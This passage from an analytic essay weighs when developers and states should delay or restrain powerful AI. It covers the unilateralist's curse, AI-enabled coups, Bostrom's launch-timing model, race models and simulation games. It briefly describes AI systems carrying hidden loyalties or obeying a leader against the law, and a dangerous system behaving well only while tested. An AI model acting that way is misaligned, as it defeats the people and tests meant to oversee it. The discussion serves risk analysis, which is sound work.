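Narrowing the rule does not help when both choices could end humanity. Suppose that building an AI system has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and that not building it leaves a 1% chance that everyone dies in a pandemic the system would have stopped. Jonas's rule forbids both choices. Someone who compares the two risks will wait, and would build if the numbers were reversed. Jonas gives a good reason to demand strong evidence before risking everyone's lives, but his rule offers no way to choose when waiting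 risks them too.

Jonas also left open who should judge the warnings. He doubted that democracies could protect the future, because their governments answer only to people now alive. He considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might be needed, and even whether rulers might have to deceive the public. Critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen replies that Jonas meant these passages to frighten readers into changing voluntarily, before someone forced them to. Dinneen may well be right, but a ruler who alone decided which warnings to heed could still be mistaken.

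### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group of well-meaning people will make too many mistakes if any one of them can act for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. Their argument has five steps:

1. Several actors can each do something that would affect everyone.
2. Each of them judges separately whether it would do more good than harm, and each can be wrong.
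3. It happens as soon as one of them decides to do it.
4. The outcome therefore depends on whoever is most optimistic, so harmful acts happen too often.
5. So each actor should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests.

Suppose an act is harmful, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each has a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one acts is 19% with two actors, about 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty, even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

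At auctions, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. The same thing may have happened in Australia in 1859. Many landowners could have released rabbits, but one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants stripped huge areas of farmland. He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies fits the pattern too, since many laboratories had the tools and nearly all held back.

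The result depends heavily on the actors making their errors independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful act would fall back to 10%. AI companies hire from the same universities and read the same research, so their errors probably overlap. But they also compete for money and prestige, which makes each of them more likely to go ahead. The model omits this competition.

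Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The first is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, though this fails if they do not know who the others are or if the information is itself dangerous. The second is for each actor to correct its own estimate by asking what it would believe if everyone else had decided against the act. In one version of their model, the values of possible acts vary around zero by as much as the typical error in estimating them. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the act's value is more than 0.54 times the typical error. With four, the estimate should be larger than the typical error itself.

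The remaining remedy is for each actor to follow the group's decision even when it disagrees, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". The actors can follow an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because tall people are no more optimistic than others. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA as an example of a group decision.

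Voting greatly reduces the number of harmful acts, but it can also suppress good ones. In the invented example below, each of ten actors has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, and only a 40% chance of recognising an unfamiliar good act.

| | Chance it happens if any one actor can go ahead | Chance it happens if six of the ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | 65% | 0.015% |
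| Good act that most misjudge | 99% | 17% |

If good and harmful acts were equally common, the vote would be the better rule only if a harmful act did at least 1.3 times as much damage as a good act did good. Giving every actor a veto, like the one each permanent member of the UN Security Council has, would be worse. If each of ten actors had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good act, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

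A vote would have stopped many good acts in history. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that societies already punish dissenters with everything from prison to lost promotions, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

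Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history overall. They suggest that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference in the past. Ellsberg's case is also unusual because the officials who would have outvoted him had helped run the war that the papers discredited. That made them poor judges of the common good, and a vote of the wider public might have gone the other way.

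Armstrong (2016) gives a more practical answer in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, which is that actors should be more careful when nothing would catch their mistakes later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because it will go through years of trials. Leaded petrol faced no such check in the 1920s, so its inventors should have been much more careful. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three. A large technology company can also release a product to a vast number of people at once, and regulators may then find it too popular to withdraw.

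A powerful actor has good reason to defer to a group when nobody could undo the actor's mistake and no later check would catch it. It has much less reason to defer when the act is reversible or the group has something to hide.

### Nobody chose the leader

A vote among those able to act may be unfair. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors able to carry out a project, two of whom favour it while millions of other people oppose it. They also note that such a vote favours enthusiasts, because people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out. A vote among the leading AI developers, for example, would leave out everyone who had decided not to build AI systems.

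This suggests an argument that does not depend on the leader being wrong:

1. Control of a sufficiently powerful technology would allow its holder to make decisions that bind everyone.
2. Nobody has the right to rule people who have not agreed to it and cannot remove their ruler.
3. Winning a technological race brings neither agreement nor a means of removal.
4. So the leader should not use its lead to rule, and should accept limits that would prevent it from doing so, however good its intentions.

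*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the danger might arise. People who seize a country need many others to obey them. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state or company executive could seize power without most of these people. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that obey a leader and ignore the law, about loyalties that a developer hides in systems it sells to the government, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful models.

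Proposed safeguards against an AI-enabled coup include rules against AI systems helping anyone to seize power, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access for several institutions instead of one. These measures restrict who can command a system and need not slow its development. No such coup has happened, so the case for them rests on reasoning about what AI may become able to do. But it also relies on the idea that rulers depend on obedience, which is far better established than any forecast about AI.

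A restrained developer, however, also decides for everyone. If a company withholds a model that could help find new medicines, patients who never agreed to wait will suffer for it. The usual argument for waiting is that the company can still release the model later, whereas people may be unable to reverse a release or a seizure of power. That is often true, but a later release won't help patients who die in the meantime.

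Restraint alone doesn't make a developer's power legitimate. The developer would have a better claim to legitimacy if it paused for a limited time, published its reasons and let a body that answers to the public decide what happens next. The panel of residents that reviewed DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a partial example.

Even a good public process cannot include future people because, as Jonas put it, "the non-existent has no lobby". A developer that hands control to the government may also be helping a head of state who wants to seize power, which is a reason to divide control among several institutions that can check one another.

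### Limits that serve the leader

A country can also hold back for selfish reasons. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asked why states that have just won a major war sometimes restrain themselves when they could dominate everyone else. He compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. His explanation amounts to this argument:

1. A leading state's advantage will eventually shrink.
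2. Weaker states that fear domination will resist the leader or join forces against it, and coercing them is expensive.
3. They will resist less if the leader ties itself to institutions in which they have a voice.
4. Such institutions can go on protecting the leader's interests after its advantage has shrunk.
5. So a leader that wants lasting influence should give up some of its power while it is still strong.

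Suppose a state that exploits its lead gains 10 units a year for five years, and then, once rivals catch up, only 2 a year for twenty years because nobody trusts it. If it binds itself at the start, it gains 7 a year and later 5. Exploiting the lead yields 90 units in total, and self-restraint yields 135. But a president who cares only about the first five years will compare 50 with 35 and exploit the lead. (All these numbers are invented.)

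The United States after 1945 is Ikenberry's best example. It exercised much of its power through organisations such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund, where its allies could influence what it did. He thinks democracies can do this more easily because outsiders can watch them make decisions and so have more reason to believe their promises. During the same years, the United States failed to agree with the Soviet Union on atomic energy. Self-binding seems to have worked with countries that already had some reason to trust the United States, but not with its main rival.

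Realists, who think that power explains most of what states do, object that a country strong enough to write the rules can also break them. They argue that Western Europe accepted American leadership mostly because it feared the Soviet army. Ikenberry's defenders can reply that institutions only need to discourage domination, not make it impossible. For example, a president who abandoned NATO would lose bases and allies that took decades to acquire.

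The argument has a bigger weakness for AI. A lead in superintelligence might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage that never shrinks. The first premise would then be false, and a selfish leader would have no reason to bind itself. But a leader could rarely be sure beforehand that its advantage would last. Nixon and Kissinger, for example, misjudged the Soviet MIRV programme. A leader who wrongly expected permanent dominance would have made enemies for nothing. Self-interest therefore favours limits while the outcome of a race is uncertain, but it would be unwise to rely on self-interest afterwards. Whether a leader can safely show restraint to rivals who may not return it is a separate problem.

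In *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen give a different self-interested argument for restraint, by which they mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments. They argue that nuclear weapons already protect the United States, so a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten American territory. They conclude that the government should spend less on deterring wars around the world and more on data, chips and energy at home.

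They also favour less punitive trade policies. China controls 98% of the world's gallium and processes 90% of its rare earths. AI hardware needs both, and China briefly restricted exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have chip-making skills that the United States cannot easily reproduce.

CSIS favors restraint in using military power but very little restraint in building AI, and it wants lighter regulation so that American companies can grow faster. The plan is sensible if AI mainly makes countries richer. But it assumes that no lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, and people who fear a decisive strategic advantage doubt that. CSIS also hopes that drones could replace many soldiers and save money. Davidson and colleagues see replacing soldiers as part of the danger, because machines might not refuse an unlawful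 order.

### Resilience and competition instead

Some critics think these arguments are mistaken about where safety comes from. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that restricting who may develop powerful models would leave a few companies in charge, and that one leak or failure could then defeat the whole system. The restrictions would also have to become more intrusive as training a given model became cheaper.

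"AI as Normal Technology" points out that a model often has too little context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. An email filter that checks links and senders is better placed to stop the fraud, and it works whichever model wrote the message. Good defences of this kind would help even if every developer ignored calls for restraint.

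Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. A society could improve its email filters after a wave of fraud, but it might not get a second chance after someone released mirror bacteria. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly, because organisations take years to adopt new tools. If they are wrong, society will have less time to build defences, and pacing would help to provide more. Restraint needs resilience too, as America showed when it neglected its defences after giving up biological weapons.

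Technological optimists are more hostile to restraint. Virginia Postrel argued in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) that societies improve through open-ended trial and error, and that attempts to control the future tend to stifle it. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), compares campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition in America, some of whom were sincere Baptists and others bootleggers who expected to profit from a ban on alcohol. He thinks large AI companies are the bootleggers, because rules would protect them from new competitors.

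The economics behind this suspicion is sound. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and half of revenue for one with $20 million. History supports the suspicion too, since DuPont and the gene-therapy companies had commercial reasons for the limits they backed. But Andreessen invests in young technology companies, so he also stands to profit from the policy he recommends. And a commercial motive doesn't show that a rule is wrong, since the ozone layer needed protection whether or not DuPont profited from protecting it. A proposed limit deserves the most suspicion when it would cost the company proposing it much less than it would cost its rivals.

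## When is waiting worth its cost?

Waiting is worthwhile when it makes a technology safer, or lets people learn something that could change their decision, faster than the delay does harm. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, and several have recently applied it to AI. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades, largely because they count different harms from delay.

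### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that can't be restored once it is developed. An owner who waits can still build later. Option value is what people gain by keeping such a choice open until they know more. It makes waiting worth more than a comparison of average gains would suggest, even to someone indifferent to risk.

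Suppose a company can launch a product that it could never withdraw. There is an 80% chance that the product is safe and gains 100, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and loses 300. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose the company could wait a year, find out whether the product is safe, and launch only if it is. Even if the delay cut the gain to 90, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average.

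The OECD notes that this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the company learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble a year later for a smaller payoff. That gamble is worth only 72 − 60 = 12, so the company should launch now. If the company could withdraw a dangerous product after losing only 30, launching now would be worth 80 − 6 = 74, slightly more than waiting.

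Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. In this example, learning is worth 60, the difference between the value of waiting with it and waiting without it. Delay reduces the payoff by 8, so the net value of waiting is 52.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect. A test that never rejected a safe product would justify the wait if it caught more than about 13% of dangerous ones. The threshold is this low because a dangerous launch does far more harm than a year's delay. But if the delay cut the gain from a safe product to less than 25, the company should launch at once, even if waiting would let it learn for certain whether the product was safe.

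### Bostrom's surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die during surgery, but will die soon without it. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who oppose building superintelligence sometimes use, and in which anyone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

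He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone's yearly risk of death were that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because the chance of surviving the launch, multiplied by 1,400, is then more than 40.

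This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a threshold of 33%. The formula also leaves out the option of launching later, after more safety research.

A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how long to wait. Let P₀ be the risk of launching today, and let safety research reduce it at a rate g, so that after t years it is P = P₀e^(−gt). Meanwhile people die at a rate m, so each person has a chance of e^(−mt) of living until the launch. If life before the launch counts for nothing, the aim is to maximise the chance of living until the launch and surviving it:

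e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀e^(−gt))

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of gP. It also costs m(1 − P), because people die who would otherwise have benefited from a successful launch. The best moment to launch is when these are equal, which happens when

P = m / (g + m)

If the risk is already below that level, there is no reason to wait. Someone who recalculated every year would get the same answer, because the rule sets a level of risk rather than a date.

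Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and the death rate is 0.025 a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. If g is 0.5, the risk falls by about 39% a year, and the rule is to launch when it reaches 4.8%, after about 2.9 years. If g is 0.1, the threshold is 20%, so the best time to launch is now. Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch, but this barely changes the result because 40 years is so short compared with 1,400.

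The death rate matters much more. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. That is less than a third of the 2.5% Bostrom assumes. He also assumes that everyone has the same risk of death every year, but most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old, so his model overestimates how many would die during a short delay.

Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would use an even lower rate, counting only the chance that something else causes human extinction during the wait. Estimates of that chance are very uncertain, but people commonly assume 0.1% a year.

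| What counts as the cost of delay | Yearly rate | Wait if g = 0.5 | Wait if g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 2.9 years | None |
| Deaths, at today's actual rate | 0.75% | 5 years | 10 years |
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 9 years | 30 years |

(The 10-year figure is slightly too high, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.)

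If safety progress is fast, waiting nine years instead of three would mean roughly 390 million more deaths from ordinary causes. It would also cut the chance that the launch kills everyone from 4.8% to 0.2%, which would save about 380 million lives on average. The two dates are therefore about equally good for people now alive, but anyone who also gives weight to future generations has a clear reason to prefer the later one.

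### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's own formula, with his 2.5% death rate, gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
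| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and waiting is often pointless if progress is very slow.

Other assumptions change the best launch date. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year it lies in the future, centuries of extra life are worth less, and the 8-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years. Aversion to gambling also favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. An earlier launch is favoured if quality of life would be much better afterwards, or if priority goes to people who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

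Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects moderate progress until a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can't study such a system before then. Once they can, he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In that case, a month of waiting adds the most safety just after the system is built. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

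Researchers could also test the system during the pause. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Developers initially consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so the average is 50%. One pass lowers that average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date. But a dangerous system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If every system passed, developers would learn nothing from the tests, and waiting for them would have no option value.

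### Consent, certain deaths and future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Patients choose their own surgery, but whoever launched superintelligence would be making the choice for everyone. Haggstrom accepts that requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want, because he thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

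Nobody has consented to a delay either, so this objection isn't in itself a reason to wait. But it does show that the surgery comparison isn't enough to determine who should decide.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Readers who discussed the paper online focused on this point. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, yet the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

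Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the first omits. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Both points are fair, but the later models still allow large risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch still has a 32% chance of killing everyone after the table's 8.8-year delay.

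The calculations give no weight to people who don't exist yet. One reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case just described, that would extend the delay from about 9 years to 22 and halve the risk at launch, to 16%.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse considering only existing people as a complete moral view. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and wanted to work out its implications separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. His critics accepted that, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that for someone who counts all future people, even very long delays could be worthwhile if the delays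 made extinction less likely.

Haggstrom suspects that Bostrom's focus on existing people lets him make a bold case for speed and then disown it when challenged. Bostrom does say that the analysis alone supports no particular policy. But his surgery comparison depends on counting only existing people, and he doesn't say so when he makes it. A hurried policymaker could easily miss that condition.

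### Three economic models

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast a technology should spread through an economy, rather than a single launch date. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. The disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology at that point can't switch back.

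Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Industries in which a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt the technology first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume it would do more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. The result reverses if a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth.

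They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax each use according to its danger, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about a technology equally fast however few industries use it. The Collingridge dilemma suggests that some effects appear only after wide use, in which case society would learn much less from a general delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that governments might instead try the technology in a few industries first.

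The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest example, society runs AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction reaches one in three (Markus Academy, 2023, summarising a talk by Jones). These figures correspond to annual growth of 10% and an annual extinction risk of 1%.

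The example uses logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Another year of AI adds 0.1 units of wellbeing to every later year and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Running AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 units. Jones's figures imply that a year of life is worth about 6 units at the start. That value rises by 0.1 with each year of growth, so it reaches 10 after 40 years, when society should stop. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the limit falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that at the start, so society should never run AI, as SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, also reports.

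The answer changes sharply if extra wealth loses its value faster. Economists measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If the coefficient is 2 and life today is worth 6 units, even infinite wealth adds only 1 more, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. The acceptable risk would be lower still in practice, because the economy would grow without AI too. But people would tolerate much more risk if AI also extended their lives, since extra years keep their value better than extra possessions, a point Bostrom's argument also depends on.

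In Jones's basic model, doing without AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already put humanity at risk. If that risk never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress. But if more advanced technology would eventually make the world safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of catastrophe is 39% if that period lasts a century and 22% if it lasts 50 years.

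Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. A poor society may accept a dangerous technology because it badly needs the income, while a rich one gives up less wellbeing by spending on precautions. Risk then rises and later falls as the economy grows. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by roughly 0.7 percentage points. In a later version (2025), they conclude that total risk is usually lowest when growth is above zero, and that the safest rate may be high.

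This is a much weaker argument for speeding up AI than it first appears, because the result applies when dangerous and protective technologies all speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves at its own pace, and speeding up only the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Faster progress may also fail to help if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from living with it, because each invention then carries its risk no matter when it arrives. Making several at once could be worse than making them one at a time. A company that speeds up its most powerful AI systems without speeding up safety research is much closer to these cases than to one in which all the technologies speed up together.

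### When a pause does harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire in practice, even if a well-designed one would help. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it mattered. Badly written rules might create paperwork without reducing the danger. Development might move to less careful countries, or into military projects if the pause exempted national security. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful surveillance system, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

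Some evidence suggests that even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for the dangers he sees in a pause, and they can't all happen together, since a pause that drives development abroad isn't also a permanent worldwide ban.

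Bostrom thinks the risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A leading developer can use its lead to pause for safety work without a new regulator, and that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government can make a pause last longer, but it may exempt its own military. An international ban could remove that exemption, but it would be the hardest of the three to lift.

He also warns that computer chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so lifting it might cause a sudden and dangerous jump. The economist Li Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the same growth in computing power can make development safer. In his model, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development schedule. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late needs only an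 eighth of that power for the schedule, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. This works only if the developer doesn't use the extra power to go faster.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the allowed risk without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. At his central estimate, that takes about 17 months, even if the developer works on nothing else. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives the developer 30 months in total. The regulator therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates.

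If safety research is just productive enough for Gan's plan to work, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers lose all the value they would have received from AI services over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan also based his estimate of how productive safety research is on that group's views. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

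Gan's model also shows a problem with delaying a pause until the final system exists, as Bostrom recommends. Safety research may achieve more at that point, but earlier systems can be dangerous too, and a late pause can't undo a catastrophe that one of them has already caused. A pause at any stage needs to include safety research. The AI Futures Project's options include a pause in which all computing power serves customers. In Gan's model, such a pause prolongs people's exposure to existing AI systems without making the next one safer.

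## Can one actor hold back while its rivals go on?

Most models of delay have one decision-maker, who can wait for as long as waiting makes the technology safer. A company or country with rivals has less freedom to wait, because a careless rival may finish first and cause the disaster that the delay was meant to prevent. It can hold back alone only for about as long as its lead lasts. To wait longer, it needs its rivals to wait too, and they all need a reason to trust one another.

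### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. If the winner's caution is 0.9, its AI has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' caution doesn't affect the risk of disaster, because they never finish.

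A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's hostility. Hostility is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with a hostility of 1, each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If both are fully cautious, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its caution to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, even after allowing for the risk of disaster. The other team's expected payoff falls to 0.405. That team does better if it also lowers its caution to 0.9, but each team's expected payoff is then 0.45, less than the 0.5 they would get if both were fully cautious.

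The two teams keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where the added risk of a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If one team returned to complete safety, it would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would halve. The chance of disaster would fall only to 44%, because the other team would usually win.

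The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when skill and caution both range from 0 to 1:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. When everyone's skill is known, a leader far ahead can be careful and still win, but a leader with a rival close behind gives up nearly all its caution. Between two fully hostile teams, the lead averages a third of the range of skill, so the winner's caution also averages a third, compared with a half when nobody's skill is known.

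Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. If skill ranges from 0 to 5 and hostility is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in this case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model treats every unit of caution as a unit of lost speed, although safety work can also make a product more useful. Each team chooses once, whereas real developers watch one another for years and can retaliate or make a deal. The model also omits customers who avoid unsafe products and governments that can punish carelessness. These simplifications make it too pessimistic. It also leaves out teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory,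 which may make it too optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could differ in their hostility and have only vague knowledge of one another.

The result about information suggests that publishing the scores of a close race could make the race worse if nothing else changes. It doesn't justify keeping everything secret, because secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that lowers hostility, and no one can check an agreement without information.

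### Races played as games

A role-playing game lets people bargain, spy and break promises, which the teams in the model cannot do. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, which represented two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among AI projects, and it could keep these choices secret. A facilitator, often by rolling dice, decided what happened, including whether a finished system was safe.

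Teams stole one another's research in most games. In quite a few, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it near the end. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI jointly, and when they did, at least one well-resourced team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying the most powerful kind of AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

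In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom recommends pausing just before deployment. But the games that went well more often included an earlier pause, before anyone had built such a system. The best results followed years of trust-building and a treaty with strong verification, and even then the players usually had to roll dice to find out whether the AI was safe.

These games can prove very little about real governments. The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and helped write the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they rarely report how often anything happened. Some of the patterns came from the rules. For example, the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. When players signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wanted to cheat, which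 may have given some players the idea.

Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. In the games, the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as the American one, but this reflects how such people imagine the Chinese government. The refusals to delay deployment are more interesting, because many players already worried about AI risk. But each team had conditions for winning, and nothing real was at stake. The games are best at revealing dangers a planner might miss, such as an attack by the country in second place.

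### Promises that a rival can believe

If the United States seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, another nuclear power might start a war to prevent it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became able to. Such a promise would limit the use of AI but not its development. It could still make a race safer by lowering hostility, as the term is used in the race model, because a country that expects to survive losing has less reason to cut corners.

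A promise is a credible commitment if others have reason to believe it will be kept. A government can try to make its promise credible by accepting a cost, and there are four kinds:

| | The government pays whatever it does later | What it pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Payment starts now | Sunk cost, such as money already spent on making AI systems follow published rules | Reducible cost, such as property left with a third party and returned if the promise holds |
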